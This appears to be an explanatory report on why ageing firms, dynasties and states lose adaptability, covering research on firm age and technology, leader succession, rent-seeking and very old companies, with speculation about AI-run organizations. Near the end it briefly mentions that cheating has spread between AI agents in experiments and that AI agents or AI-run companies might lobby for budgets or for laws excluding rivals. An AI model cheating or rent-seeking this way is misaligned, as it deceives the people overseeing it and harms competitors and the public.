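Crouzet and colleagues took 10,876 twentieth-century inventions from Wikipedia and used a language model to judge whether a young firm (less than ten years old) or an old one had commercialized each most successfully. Old firms' share of the successes was roughly in line with their share of employment, about 80 percent. The language model could not give a clear answer for some inventions, so the shares of successes are approximate. DuPont was more than a century old when it introduced nylon, and established manufacturers also did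 best with antibiotics, television and jet engines. New firms did best with cars, aircraft, semiconductors and software. They also count Amazon's cloud computing business as a success for an established company, although by the dates Crouzet and colleagues give, Amazon was only eight years old.

One view is that established firms do well when a technology suits the way they already work. General Electric's experience with generators and turbines helped it make jet engines. Software was harder for car makers because hardware engineering rewards attention to detail and preventing errors, while software engineering rewards flexibility and creativity.

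In their model, a firm starts with one line of business and writes a rule each time it solves a new problem. The rules are useful, because the next time the same problem arises the firm can deal with it at no cost. Later the firm gets the chance to start a second line of business that needs different occupations. When a problem comes up there, the managers of the old business may object to the proposed solution. The new managers then have to form a committee and justify their plan against the existing rules. The share of a new manager's time left for productive work is

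η = 1 − γ × |Δ|,

where |Δ| is the difference in working style between the two businesses, which sets the chance of a dispute, and γ is the time it takes to settle one. Older firms have more rules and therefore a higher γ.

Suppose γ is 0.1 in a young firm and 0.6 in an old one. If the new business has a similar style to the old, with |Δ| = 0.05, the young firm's managers lose 0.5 percent of their time and the old firm's lose 3 percent. If the styles differ more, with |Δ| = 0.5, they lose 5 and 30 percent. Age is therefore a serious handicap only when the new work is very different from the old. As a check, Crouzet and colleagues analysed employees' online reviews of their companies and found that people at older firms more often mentioned rules and complained about wasteful meetings.

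To measure |Δ| in real industries, they used US government ratings of how much each occupation requires 16 traits, such as attention to detail, cooperation and innovation. An industry's workstyle is the average of its occupations' ratings, weighted by the number of people in each occupation. They then compared the text of new patents with descriptions of each occupation's tasks. Employment tends to fall in occupations whose routine tasks resemble new patents, and to rise in those whose non-routine tasks do. They used this pattern to predict how far new technology would shift an industry's workstyle over the next five years.

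In Crouzet and colleagues' data from 2003 to 2019, a one-standard-deviation increase in an industry's predicted change in workstyle was associated with about 0.3 log points, or roughly 35 percent, more venture capital investment in that industry. Neither the total number of patents nor a measure of patents in rapidly evolving fields was significantly associated with investment. Crouzet and colleagues conclude that the volume of new technology doesn't matter, but industries with more breakthrough patents, which differ from earlier patents and resemble many later ones, did attract significantly more investment. Accounting for breakthrough patents reduced the effect of workstyle only slightly.

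Among listed companies, a workstyle shift of the same size was associated with roughly 2 percent more sales growth over five years for a five-year-old company and 2.6 percent less for a fifty-year-old one. Investors also valued younger companies more highly when they could expect such a shift. In census data on firms up to 25 years old, employment grew faster in the youngest groups. Differences in size or access to finance did not explain these results. No patent count, including that of breakthroughs, significantly affected the growth gap between young and old companies.

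The findings are correlations, and the venture capital comparison adjusts for the year but not for lasting differences between industries. Investors may favour fields such as software for other reasons. Still, the results for listed companies agree with those from the wider census data, which makes the general pattern fairly credible. Old firms can handle a good deal of new technology but have the most trouble when it requires a different kind of organization.

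### Which obstacles depend on human staff

Each of these mechanisms combines human behaviour with constraints that would affect any organization.

| Mechanism | Steps that need human members | Steps that would bind any organization |
|---|---|---|
| Structural inertia | Staff resist new roles and learn them slowly | Customers want reliability, and procedures depend on one another |
| Competence trap | People prefer familiar work out of habit | Practice makes the old method cheaper, and the new one's potential is uncertain |
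| Disruptive innovation | Managers avoid projects that could harm their careers | Existing customers don't want the new product, which may also reduce profits on the old one |
| Old rules | Managers defend their own rules in committees | Rules and shared facilities suit the old task |

Replacing the staff with AI would remove most of the items in the middle column, along with internal lobbying by managers whose departments stand to lose. Some would probably remain in another form. An AI system might keep applying outdated rules because its software or instructions depend on them, and old software can itself decay. But an AI that could review every rule in a day would spend much less time on disputes than the committees in the Crouzet model do.

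The last column includes investments a company has already made. AI management doesn't make a factory built for one product or a ten-year supply contract more adaptable. Igami's estimate is the best available indication of how much such constraints matter, though it covers only one industry. If the causes of delay added up, an AI-run disk-drive company with the same products and customers would still have been delayed more than half as long, even if human weakness explained the rest.

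Owners can avoid some of these constraints by putting the new business in a separate company. Crouzet and colleagues note that companies with the same investors often keep their operations apart, probably for good reason. A new company has no old rules or factories and no existing customers to please. But an owner of both companies still loses money when the new product takes sales from the old one.

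## Succession of leaders and heirs

The death of a founder can ruin a small young company, but large companies replace their chief executives about once a decade and usually survive the change. So the claim that organizations lose power because their leaders die is much stronger for start-ups than for the companies whose power worries people.

"The succession problem" usually refers to three different problems at once. A company may lose an exceptional leader whom no available successor can match. The handover may do damage even if the successor is just as good, because decisions have to wait and staff have to get used to someone new. Or the owners may choose from a narrow pool, such as their own children, and pass over better candidates. These problems have different remedies. Copying an AI leader might prevent the first, but a company run by people can already reduce the third by considering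 outsiders.

### When a founder dies

*Entrepreneur Death and Startup Performance* (Becker and Hvide, 2022) compares Norwegian start-ups whose founders died with similar start-ups whose founders lived. It covers nearly 1,500 deaths. As with chief executives, the timing of a founder's death usually has little to do with the state of the business. Sales of the larger start-ups fell by about 60 percent on average, while the main effect on small ones was that more closed.

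Monash Business School's *Can a company survive the sudden death of an entrepreneur?* (2021) uses data from 73,000 firms founded between 1999 and 2015 and defines an entrepreneur as anyone who held at least 10 percent of a firm at its founding. An entrepreneur's death lowered a start-up's chance of being in the top tenth by sales or employment by about 2.5 percentage points, roughly a quarter of the average start-up's chance.

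Becker and Hvide attribute most of this damage to the loss of an exceptional person rather than to the handover. The death of a founder who ran a young company did much more harm than the death of a hired chief executive, although both force a handover. Disruption from a handover should also fade as the successor settles in, but an earlier version of the study, *Do Entrepreneurs Matter?* (2015), followed 205 companies whose majority owners died and found no sign of recovery after four or five years. The deaths of employees who owned a minority stake had no clear effect, so grief and upheaval in a small group don't seem to explain the result either.

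The comparison between founders and hired executives has weaknesses. In the earlier version, the difference in company survival fell just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. A founder's death, unlike a hired executive's, also passes a large block of shares to heirs, so the change of owners could cause part of the damage. But Monash Business School notes that the effect was weaker when the founder had provided money without working in the business, so ownership is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

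The Australian phone retailer Crazy John's shows how a founder's death can lead to several of the exits described earlier. Its founder, John Ilhan, died suddenly in October 2007. By the following year his widow had sold her 75 percent stake to Vodafone for $150 million, and less than five years later Vodafone announced it would close the stores.

Most of the Norwegian companies were tiny. In the earlier version, they had about four employees on average in their first year, and Becker and Hvide found no effect among the largest fifth, those with more than eight. The 2022 study covers about seven times as many deaths and finds large effects in larger start-ups, so it is better evidence. But neither version can show what happens to a company with thousands of employees.

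### When the chief executive of a listed company dies

Jenter, Matveyev and Roth (2024), in *Good and Bad CEOs*, studied 449 chief executives of listed US companies who died in office between 1980 and 2012, 152 of them suddenly. On the day of the news, the company's shares fell by an average of 1.72 percent relative to the market. The average fall over four days was 1.02 percent, too small to distinguish from chance. Quigley, Crossland and Campbell (2017), in *Shareholder Perceptions of the Changing Impact of CEOs*, also found a first-day fall, of 0.92 percent, after 240 sudden deaths between 1950 and 2009.

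These share price results are not directly comparable with the 60 percent fall in sales in Norway, but survival gives a fairer comparison. In the earlier Norwegian study, a founder's death reduced a company's chance of still being active by about 15 percentage points, whereas Jenter and colleagues found no average effect on the failure rate among the listed US companies.

Share prices moved little on average, but some companies had large gains or losses. In the four days around a sudden death, a tenth of the companies lost at least 13 percent of their value and another tenth gained at least 11 percent. In an ordinary period of the same length, those figures were about 6 percent each way. The table shows how the average reaction varied.

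| Group | Average change in share price over four days, relative to the market |
|---|---|
| Chief executive under 59 | −3.4% |
| Chief executive over 65 | +4.4% |
| Founder under 59 | −5.9% |
| Founder over 65 | +7.0% |
| Smallest third of companies | −6.7% |
| Largest third of companies | +1.6% (could be chance) |

Investors thus tended to welcome the deaths of older leaders. When the head of the sweet manufacturer Tootsie Roll died unexpectedly in January 2015, the company's value rose by 7 percent, or about $140 million (Gilroy 2016, *Market reactions to sudden CEO deaths highlight CEOs' importance*). But Jenter and colleagues found clear gains only where the chief executive was over 62 and had served for more than 14 years. They suggest that such people had become too entrenched for the board to remove, or that the company was overpaying them.

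Over the next two years, profitability tended to fall at the companies whose shares had dropped most and rise at those whose shares had gained most, so the investors were not simply guessing. Average profitability across all the companies hardly changed. A leader who never died would therefore have spared some of these companies a serious loss but left others with a chief executive they needed to replace.

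Quigley and colleagues also found that share prices moved more, up or down, after the deaths of chief executives in recent decades than after such deaths in the 1950s and 1960s. Shareholders seem to have come to believe that the choice of chief executive matters more.

### Whether succession kills large companies

Large companies are used to replacing their leaders. The S&P 1500, an index of large, medium-sized and smaller US companies, had 168 new chief executives appointed in 2025, according to figures from the recruitment firm Spencer Stuart reported by Umoh (2026) in *Companies are cycling through CEOs—and replacing them with first-timers*. At that rate each company would change its leader every 8.9 years, close to the average tenure of 8.5 years. There were more appointments in 2025 than in any year since 2010, so the usual interval is probably nearer to ten years.

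A leader's sudden death is about the hardest kind of succession, since nobody can plan its date. If succession often caused companies to disappear, many should do so soon after such a death. Jenter and colleagues could follow 414 companies for three years after a leader's death, whether sudden or after an illness. Of these, 7.2 percent failed and 14.5 percent were sold, and neither rate differed significantly from the rate among companies of similar size in the same industry. The combined 21.7 percent is close to the 21.4 percent expected over three years at the yearly exit rate of 7.7 percent that Loderer and Waelchli found among all listed companies.

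A sample of 414 companies is too small to rule out a modest effect. But even on the rather pessimistic assumption that each succession adds 5 percentage points to the chance that a company ends, one succession a decade would add about half a percentage point to the yearly risk. That is less than a tenth of the 5.8 percent hazard that Daepp and colleagues estimated for listed companies. Removing it would lengthen their half-life from about 12 years to about 13.

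Individual leaders can still determine whether a company survives. Jenter and colleagues found that the third of companies whose shares reacted worst to a leader's sudden death had a three-year failure rate 8.5 percentage points higher than comparable companies, while the third whose shares reacted best had a rate 5.7 points lower. The difference between the two groups narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. If the difference is real, a new leader rescues some companies and ruins others, and the two effects roughly cancel out on average.

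These studies concern leaders who die in office. Retirement may end more companies, because executives near 65 are more willing to accept a takeover bid, as described earlier. But that effect comes from the leader's own incentives near the end of a career.

### Choosing from a narrow pool

Family companies often choose a new leader from a few relatives. It is hard to measure how much this hurts performance, because families don't choose at random. In Denmark, companies that appointed a relative were already smaller and more profitable than those that appointed an outsider. A family may also appoint an outsider because it expects trouble, which would make outsiders look worse than they are.

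Bennedsen, Nielsen and colleagues (2006), in *Inside the Family Firm*, got around this by using the sex of the departing chief executive's first child. They studied 5,334 successions in Danish companies between 1994 and 2002, a third of which went to a relative by blood or marriage. A relative took over in 39 percent of cases when the first child was a boy, compared with 29.4 percent when the first child was a girl.

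The sex of the first child can serve as a statistical instrument, which is something that influences a choice but has no other connection with the outcome. The sex of a first child is random, and more than 80 percent of these first children were born before 1980, when few parents could find out the sex before birth. Parents whose first child was a boy and parents whose first child was a girl also had companies of similar size, age and profitability before the succession, and similar numbers of children and divorce rates. Any later difference in profitability between the two groups should therefore come from the choice of successor.

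Profitability, measured as operating profit divided by assets, fell by at least 0.8 percentage points more in the companies of parents with a first-born son. Most of these companies would have made the same choice if the child had been a girl. Only about 9.6 in every 100 appointed a relative because the first child was a boy, so the effect on each of them must be much larger:

0.8 / 0.096 ≈ 8 percentage points.

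Bennedsen and colleagues' main estimates all put the loss from family succession at 6 percentage points or more of return on assets, though their summary claims only that it is at least 4. Either loss is very large, given that the average company earned 6.5 percent on its assets. A simple comparison of relatives with outsiders gives a loss of only about 1.4 points. The main estimates rely on an instrument that measures the effect only in companies where having a son tipped the decision towards a relative, and families that insist on a male heir may be choosing from an especially narrow pool. It is therefore fairly certain that family succession reduced profits in these companies, but the size of the loss in a typical company is much less certain.

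Lower profits under family successors did not clearly make companies fail more often. Bennedsen and colleagues found that companies run by family successors were no less likely to go bankrupt or be liquidated than those run by outsiders, and that among the less profitable half of companies, the family-run ones were more likely to. This is evidence against the idea that relatives earn lower profits because they run companies more cautiously.

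American evidence points more directly to the narrowness of the pool. Pérez-González, in *Inherited Control and Firm Performance* (2006), examined 335 successions at listed US companies with a large shareholder or an involved family. Within three years, return on assets was 14 percent lower at companies whose new chief executive was related to the departing one, the founder or a large shareholder than at companies that appointed someone unrelated. This figure is a proportion of the return, whereas the Danish figures are percentage points. The relatives were on average eight years younger when appointed.

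Pérez-González then divided the relatives by whether they had attended a selective college, as a rough sign of ability. Firms led by relatives who had not attended one had returns about 25 percent lower than firms led by unrelated successors, while those led by relatives who had attended one showed no significant shortfall. The harm therefore seems to come from giving the job to someone who could not have won it in open competition, more than from kinship itself. Some Japanese business families have avoided the problem by adopting capable adults as heirs.

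A company can have few candidates to choose from even if it doesn't favour relatives. Sauvagnat and Schivardi (2023), in *Are Executives in Short Supply?*, studied Italian companies where an executive under 60 had died. The return on assets fell by about 0.8 percentage points in the year of the death and the three years after it, compared with an average return of 4 percent. The fall occurred only where few executives in the same industry worked nearby. There it was 1.8 points, and the return took four years to recover. Companies in those places hired less educated replacements, who were more likely to leave within a few years.

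Italian companies with many candidates nearby suffered no significant loss when an executive died. They should have if the handover itself caused large losses or the executive's knowledge of the company were irreplaceable. For established companies, the supply of good successors seems to matter more than the disruption of changing leaders. AI could reduce these losses without running the company, for instance by helping a remote business find and assess candidates.

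### Dynasties and monarchies

Pérez-González begins with Thomas Paine's complaint that hereditary monarchy often gives mankind "an ass for a lion". Rulers, like family companies, have often chosen their successors from a very small pool. But a disputed succession can get a ruler's followers killed, which changes what counts as a good way to choose a successor.

In the *Muqaddimah* (1377), the North African historian Ibn Khaldun argued that dynasties usually weaken over three generations. He thought conquerors succeeded because of *asabiyya*, or group solidarity, and that hard life in the desert strengthened it. The first generation of a dynasty stays tough and shares power among its members. In the second, the ruler keeps the glory to himself and his followers grow used to comfort and obedience. By the third, they have forgotten the old life and can no longer defend themselves, so the ruler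 hires outsiders to fight for him. Ibn Khaldun counted a generation as 40 years, so he put a dynasty's usual span at about 120 years.

He also described how a family loses its prestige over four generations. The founder knows the work it took to build the family's position, and his son learns from him directly. The grandson can only imitate what he has heard about, and the great-grandson believes that people owe him respect because of his birth.

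This second account combines the loss of an exceptional founder with a narrow pool of heirs, each further removed from the founder's experience. The decline of *asabiyya* goes beyond the three problems of succession because the whole ruling group changes, so even a brilliant heir would inherit followers unwilling to fight. Dynasties also decline on a less regular schedule than Ibn Khaldun suggested. The Capetian kings passed the French crown down the male line from 987 to 1328, and the Ottoman dynasty lasted about six centuries.

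In *Delivering Stability* (2014), Andrej Kokkonen and Anders Sundell tested how the rule of succession affected a monarch's safety, using data on 961 monarchs in 42 European states between 1000 and 1800. Rivals deposed fewer monarchs in states that practised primogeniture, under which the eldest son inherits, than in states that elected their kings or let a brother inherit.

Kokkonen and Sundell explain this by a dilemma that every autocrat faces. If there is no heir, nobles have little reason to stay loyal to an ageing king, because he can't reward them after his death. If he names a powerful adult as his heir, that person has the means and a motive to remove him early. An eldest son is usually a generation younger than the king and can wait for the throne, whereas a brother of about the king's age might die before inheriting it.

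Primogeniture limits the choice to a single heir in exchange for a safer handover. States that adopted it may have been more stable to begin with, so the rule may not explain all of the difference. But in *Leader Succession and Civil War* (2020), Kokkonen and Sundell used the natural deaths of monarchs, whose timing is closer to random, and found that successions substantially increased the risk of civil war and that hereditary succession reduced this risk.

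Companies can usually choose successors more freely than monarchies can because courts and company law protect the handover. A disappointed candidate for chief executive may resign but cannot seize the position by force. An open contest is dangerously disruptive in a monarchy, but in most large companies the disruption matters less than the quality of the successor.

### Succession under dictators

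The economist Bryan Caplan argues in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008) that totalitarian regimes tend to soften when a new leader takes over. After Stalin died in 1953, his successors released many prisoners, and Nikita Khrushchev denounced Stalin's crimes in 1956. After Mao died in 1976, Deng Xiaoping gained power and began market reforms. Caplan therefore worries about technology that would extend a dictator's life, since it would make successions rarer. An AI system that ruled without needing a successor would raise the same concern.

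In these cases the regimes mainly lost an exceptional person, although Stalin and Mao were exceptional partly because they were willing to use terror on a vast scale. Their deaths harmed the old system but were a relief to most of the people living under it. Stalin's colleagues also had reason to prefer a milder successor, because another Stalin might have killed them.

Caplan's pattern rests on very few cases, and there are exceptions. Stalin succeeded Lenin and was far more brutal. In North Korea, power passed from father to son in 1994 and again in 2011 without a comparable softening. Keeping the succession within one family may have helped prevent it, since an heir whose claim depends on his father and grandfather has good reason not to denounce them. Choosing leaders from a narrow pool can therefore help a regime preserve its goals, even though it would reduce a company's profits.

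The deaths of Stalin and Mao also changed policy, but their parties survived. The Soviet Communist Party stayed in power for another 38 years, and the Chinese Communist Party still governed China in 2026, 50 years after Mao's death.

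## Rules, rent-seeking and decay inside ageing organizations

An organization can lose its ability to adapt even if it always finds good leaders. In 1982, the economist Mancur Olson described how this happens to countries as interest groups accumulate and increasingly obstruct change, a condition he called institutional sclerosis. Other economists have applied similar reasoning to companies, where managers compete for budgets and promotions. Much of this decay depends on members putting their own interests first, so a company run by AI might avoid it if its AI systems had no such interests.

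### Olson's argument about nations

Olson began with the free-rider problem. If a lobby wins subsidies for all farmers, those who paid nothing towards the campaign benefit as much as those who contributed, so each farmer has a reason to leave the work to others. Small groups cope better because members notice who isn't contributing. Large groups usually need to offer something that only members can have. Econlib gives Olson's example of the Illinois Farm Bureau, which lobbied for subsidies and attracted farmers with cheap car insurance.

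In *The Rise and Decline of Nations* (1982), Olson argued that small groups gain more by redistributing wealth than by creating it. Suppose steel producers receive 1 percent of national income. A reform that raised national income by $1 billion would bring them only $10 million, so they would not spend $20 million campaigning for it. A limit on steel imports might transfer $100 million to them while reducing national income by $500 million. They would bear $5 million of that loss and still gain $95 million overall. Rent-seeking is economists' term for such efforts to win a larger share of existing wealth.

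Even small groups take time to organize, so Olson expected stable countries to accumulate more of them. *Explaining the Rain* (Heckelman, 2007) sets out Olson's view that these groups slow growth by delaying new technologies and keeping workers and money in declining industries. A revolution or foreign occupation can destroy the groups, but constant upheaval creates new openings for rent-seeking. Growth should therefore be fastest after an upheaval that people expect to be the last for a long time.

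Olson made an exception for very broad organizations, because their members bear much of the damage the organizations cause. He used it to explain why Sweden had good economic growth after the Second World War even though its lobbies had survived intact: nearly all of its unionized manual workers belonged to one large organization. The exception is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test, because a researcher who sees that a country grew can then decide that its lobbies were broad.

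### Germany, Japan and other tests

The best-known evidence for Olson's theory is the rapid growth of West Germany and Japan after 1945. He argued that dictatorship, war and occupation had broken up their interest groups, which needed years to re-form. But a country with ruined factories and displaced workers can also grow quickly just by recovering.

*West German Growth and Institutions, 1945-90* finds that West Germany's growth in the 1950s was exceptional compared with that of other countries. Investment, labour and catching up with richer countries explain growth from 1960 to 1973 well, but they do not fully explain growth in the 1950s, and Olson's theory could explain some of the rest. However, Eichengreen and Ritschl (2008), in *Understanding West German Economic Growth in the 1950s*, attribute much of the rapid growth to the shock of the war and its consequences, and find little support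 for the idea that a shake-up of institutions caused it.

In *Institutions and Economic Growth*, Booth, Melling and Dartmann (1997) compared West Germany, Sweden and Britain between 1945 and 1955, and argued that markets and politics can shape institutions as well as being shaped by them.

Olson ran his own statistical test on American states. Older states had more union members and slower income growth, and states with more union members also grew more slowly. For the former Confederate states, he counted age from the end of the Civil War. This made much of the South "young", but the South was also poor, and poor regions often grow quickly as they catch up with richer ones.

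Heckelman reviewed more than 50 works on Olson's theory and concluded that they generally support it, though with exceptions. Only a handful directly tested whether stable societies accumulate interest groups, which is the step in the argument that most resembles ageing. Most examined how stability or the strength of interest groups relates to growth.

### Lobbying for a budget

In 1988, Paul Milgrom and John Roberts applied this kind of reasoning within the firm. They called employees' efforts to sway decisions in their own favour "influence activities", such as cultivating a superior or reporting only good news about a project. Managers can't simply ignore their staff, because staff often have information that managers need.

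Suppose a company has two divisions, A and B, each with 100 days of management time. A day spent managing adds $0.1 million to a division's output. Head office also has a budget of $20 million to divide between them, and each dollar of it adds a dollar of output in either division. Head office divides the budget in proportion to the days each division spends lobbying. If A lobbies for a days and B for b days, A's output in millions of dollars is

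20 × a / (a + b) + 0.1 × (100 − a).

One more day of lobbying costs A $0.1 million and gains it about $20b / (a + b)² million. When both divisions lobby equally, the gain is $5/a million, which equals the cost at 50 days, so each division lobbies for 50 days. Each then receives $10 million, the same as under an equal split, but the company produces $30 million instead of $40 million. If either division stopped lobbying alone, its own output would fall from $15 million to $10 million.

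### Why companies adopt rigid rules

Head office could stop the divisions from competing for larger shares by promising an equal split whatever they say. Milgrom and Roberts thought companies adopt many seemingly wasteful bureaucratic rules to discourage such lobbying. For instance, an airline that lets its cabin crew choose routes in order of seniority gives them little reason to lobby whoever draws up the schedule.

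A fixed rule for dividing the budget loses a lot of output when circumstances change. Suppose the market for B's products collapses while A gains new opportunities, so that a dollar of the budget now adds 20 cents of output in B and $2 in A. If they lobby for the budget instead, B has little to gain and spends about 3 days on it, while A spends 33 days and wins ten-elevenths of the budget.

| | Total output with lobbying | Total output with a fixed equal split |
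|---|---|---|
| Ordinary year | $30 million | $40 million |
| Year when B's market has collapsed | $53 million | $42 million |

With these numbers, the rule is worthwhile if more than about 53 percent of years are ordinary. But if B's managers valued a large budget for its own sake, they would keep lobbying hard, and the equal split would be better even in the bad year.

*Why organizations fail*, a survey by Garicano and Rayo (2015), describes a related model by the economist Sylvain Chassang. In the model, a fixed routine removes the temptation to propose poor projects for private gain, but it also keeps out good ones.

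Unwritten rules can be just as rigid. Under the "HP Way", the computer maker Hewlett-Packard gave its staff autonomy and a job for life in return for responsibility and openness. This worked well while the company was small and innovative. When it moved into personal computers and printers, it needed more central coordination and lower costs. According to Garicano and Rayo, employees couldn't tell how much of the proposed change was necessary and how much was management breaking its promise. Cooperation deteriorated, and the company missed the opportunity the internet offered.

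### How the losers from a change can block it

Garicano and Rayo also simplify a model by James Dow and Enrico Perotti, in which people who would lose from a new technology can block it. Suppose two employees share an output of $100 million equally. A new technology would raise output to $180 million but make one of them much more important, so the winner would get $162 million and the loser $18 million. The loser can refuse to cooperate. The firm would then produce only $60 million, which it could still earn from its established reputation, and each employee would get $30 million.

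The loser would get $30 million by refusing and $18 million by cooperating. The winner foresees this and keeps the old technology. Both would gain if the winner could promise the loser enough compensation, but the model assumes such promises are not binding. If the firm's reputation were worth only $20 million, refusing would bring the loser just $10 million, and the change would go ahead. Success therefore makes it easier to obstruct change in a firm. The winner might also leave and set up a new firm. Even if that cost $50 million, the winner's share would be $117 million, and the old firm would fail.

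The Cincinnati exchange went fully electronic in 1978, but by 2005 the New York Stock Exchange had introduced only a partly electronic system. The specialists who handled trading on the New York floor stood to lose their business and had the power to block the change. The retailer Sears had long known that its 101-year-old catalogue business was losing money, but it overcame resistance to closing the catalogue only after the whole company lost about $4 billion in 1992.

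Garicano and Rayo treat such cases as parables, because anyone can find examples that suit a theory. As a check, they considered the ten largest American bankruptcies between 1980 and 2014. By their reading, failure to adapt contributed to only two, General Motors and Chrysler, and both had other organizational problems too. Four were financial firms that had pursued short-term gains at the risk of disaster. The list over-represents financial firms because of the 2008 crisis, and it omits companies that decline slowly and then sell themselves. Still, it offers little evidence that vested interests are the main reason very large firms fail. Garicano and Rayo add that economists have not systematically tested theories of resistance to change.

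### Evidence from older firms and internal budgets

Loderer and Waelchli's 2009 study offers growing rigidity and rent-seeking by insiders as two explanations for the falling profitability of ageing listed companies. Older firms had weaker governance, larger boards and higher pay for chief executives, as the rent-seeking explanation predicts, but none of these is a direct measure of lobbying. Companies also tend to sell shares to the public when business is going well, so some later decline in profits would occur even without organizational decay.

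Lower profits don't necessarily shorten a company's life, since older listed firms are less likely to fail or be taken over. Internal decay may make a company less efficient for decades before it threatens the company's survival, if it ever does.

Studies of internal budgets provide more direct evidence of influence. In *Opening the Black Box* (2013), Markus Glaser, Florencio Lopez-de-Silanes and Zacharias Sautner examined planned and actual spending inside one multinational conglomerate. When the company had unexpected cash, more powerful managers obtained larger budgets, and their units later performed worse. In *Divisional Managers and Internal Capital Markets* (2013), Ran Duchin and Denis Sosyura found that division heads with social ties to the chief executive received more money. In poorly governed companies, this favouritism made investment less efficient. But where head office struggled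 to get reliable information about the divisions, the ties made investment more efficient by helping information reach the chief executive. Neither result shows that favouritism grows as a company ages.

### Whether states become more fragile with age

States can show slow decay that few companies would last long enough to experience. In *The vulnerability of aging states* (2023), Marten Scheffer and colleagues analysed 324 states that existed between 2000 BC and AD 1800. A state's risk of ending rose for about its first two centuries and then levelled off. Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024) reports that a second database, of 291 political units, showed the same pattern.

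Samuel Arbesman had reached a different conclusion in 2011. He studied 41 empires from between 3000 BC and AD 600 and found that an empire was as likely to end when young as when old. A sample that small could have hidden a moderate rise in risk, but sample size can't fully explain the disagreement, because *On the Life Cycle of Empires* (Ciliberti, 2025) examined 168 empires and also found lifespans consistent with a constant risk. Their average lifespan was 298 years, with a standard deviation of 310. A constant risk would make the two equal, while a steadily rising risk would make the standard deviation smaller than the average. Ciliberti notes that failing to reject a constant risk does not prove it.

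The studies also count different things. In Ciliberti's data, the Roman and Byzantine empires are a single empire that lasted more than a thousand years, but each Chinese dynasty is counted separately. Scheffer and colleagues used a dataset of states in general, not just empires. An "end" in that dataset can be the collapse of a whole society or just a coup that replaced the ruling family (Kemp 2024, *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset*).

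The rules for including a state could produce some of the apparent ageing. Kemp required a state to have institutions that could work without relying on a ruler's charisma. A state that fell apart when its founder died might be left out of the data, and short-lived states probably left fewer records. Leaving out early collapses would make young states look safer than they were.

Neither Arbesman's result nor Scheffer's identifies a cause, because both use only the dates when states began and ended. Rising risk could come from interest groups, but also from exhausted soil, growing inequality or conflict within the elite. A constant risk could mean that outside shocks matter most, or that the effects of decay and growing experience cancel out. Even a list of the events that ended each state would not identify the cause. Tim Kohler, one of Scheffer's co-authors, argues in Washington State University's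 *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* that droughts and other disasters are often only triggers, whose effect depends on a society's internal condition. To test Olson's explanation, researchers would need to measure how interest groups changed during each state's life.

The result for states may also have little relevance to companies. Half of listed American companies exit within about 12 years, so a process that takes two centuries to develop would affect very few of them. It would matter more for an AI-run organization that had avoided the usual causes of exit.

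### Private interests and accumulated rules

Influence activities require members whose goals differ from the organization's, but those members don't have to be human. In the budget example, each division maximizes its own output. AI agents would have the same reason to lobby if their company judged them by their own division's results. In experiments, cheating has spread from one AI agent to another. Blocking a new technology likewise requires someone who expects to lose from it and has the power to obstruct it.

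If both divisions cared only about the company's total output, they would have no reason to exaggerate. Head office could give the whole budget to A when B's market collapsed, and output would reach $60 million, compared with $53 million under lobbying and $42 million under the fixed split. A shared goal would thus save the time spent on lobbying and make some rigid rules, such as the fixed split, unnecessary.

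Shared goals inside a company would not stop it from lobbying the government. Olson thought small groups could organize easily, and a few large AI-run companies would be such a group. They might stay flexible while winning laws that keep out their rivals.

Rules can also pile up in an organization where everyone wants the same thing. A company may add one rule after an accident, another to satisfy a regulator and a third to make two computer systems work together. Each may be sensible, but later rules depend on earlier ones, so removing any of them becomes risky. Crouzet and colleagues describe meetings and disputes over old rules, which add to this burden when managers have departments to defend.

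Procedures that suit each part of an organization can also fail when the parts work together. In 1994, two US Air Force jets shot down two US Army helicopters over Iraq, killing everyone aboard the helicopters. Garicano and Rayo attribute this to incompatible codes. The two services used the same terms for different areas of the no-fly zone, and the helicopters answered an electronic identification request with the wrong code. Neither service had anything to gain from the confusion. AI systems could search for such conflicts much faster than people, but they would still have to work out which old rules were safe to remove.

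## Organizations that have lasted for centuries

Some organizations have replaced all their members dozens of times and still exist, so human mortality alone does not stop an organization from lasting for centuries. But most very old companies are small, and governments closed many of the large religious and academic bodies that might have lasted longer.

### When an organization counts as the same one

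The Japanese temple builder Kongo Gumi is often described as the world's oldest company. By tradition it began in 578, when three craftsmen came from the Korean kingdom of Baekje to build a temple. According to Bloomberg, as quoted in Ancient Origins' *Kongo Gumi*, the company failed because it borrowed heavily in the 1980s to invest in property, which then lost much of its value, and because demand for temple building fell sharply from 1998.

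In January 2006 Kongo Gumi moved its temple business and most of its employees to a new subsidiary of Takamatsu, a larger construction group. The old company kept the property business, changed its name and filed for bankruptcy that July with debts of about 4 billion yen. Daepp and colleagues cite this as an example of how even the oldest company can end. But The Asia Business Daily's *As Expected of the Land of Artisans* counts Kongo Gumi as 1,444 years old and still in business. According to Open Culture, its carpenters still work in eight independent groups, and in 2020 one member of the Kongo family remained.

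Stora Enso, a Finnish and Swedish maker of packaging and wood products, began as a copper mine at Falun in Sweden. A deed of 1288 records a bishop's one-eighth share in the mine. The business later moved into iron, timber and paper, became a modern limited company in 1888, closed the mine in 1992 and merged with the Finnish company Enso in 1998. It changed its product, owners and legal form without a collapse like that of Kongo Gumi, which kept its product but lost its owners and legal entity.

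Whether either is "the same organization" depends on the reason for asking. If the question is about lasting power, continuous control of resources matters more than a name or a craft. By that standard, the Kongo family's organization ended in 2006, even though the carpenters kept building temples.

### Adopted heirs in Japan

Japanese business families can widen their choice of leaders by adopting a talented adult, who takes the family name and often marries a daughter. Of the 80,790 adoptions Japan registered in 2000, 98 percent were of adults. Osamu Matsuda, a young bank employee, was adopted this way in 1958 into the family that ran the car maker Suzuki, and he became the company's president in 1978. He later chose his son-in-law over his son as heir.

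In *Adoptive expectations*, Mehrotra, Morck and colleagues (2013) followed 1,367 companies from 1962 to 2000. These were nearly all the non-financial companies that had been on a Japanese stock exchange between 1949 and 1970.

| Type of company | Average return on assets |
|---|---|
| Run by its founder | 7.1% |
| Run by an adopted heir or son-in-law | 5.8% |
| Run by a blood heir | 4.6% |
| Run by a hired manager, with the family still a large shareholder | 3.8% |
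| No founding family involved | 4.2% |

Adjusting for size, age, debt, industry and year roughly halved the gap between adopted and blood heirs, to about 0.6 percentage points. The adopted group includes sons-in-law whom the family never formally adopted. Because families don't choose heirs at random, Mehrotra and colleagues also examined 425 changes of control and compared profitability in the two years before and after each. The change in return on assets was 2.2 points better under adopted heirs than under blood heirs, and 3.0 points better than under hired managers. These estimates are less certain than the full sample size suggests, because only 42 of the successions went to adopted heirs or sons-in-law.

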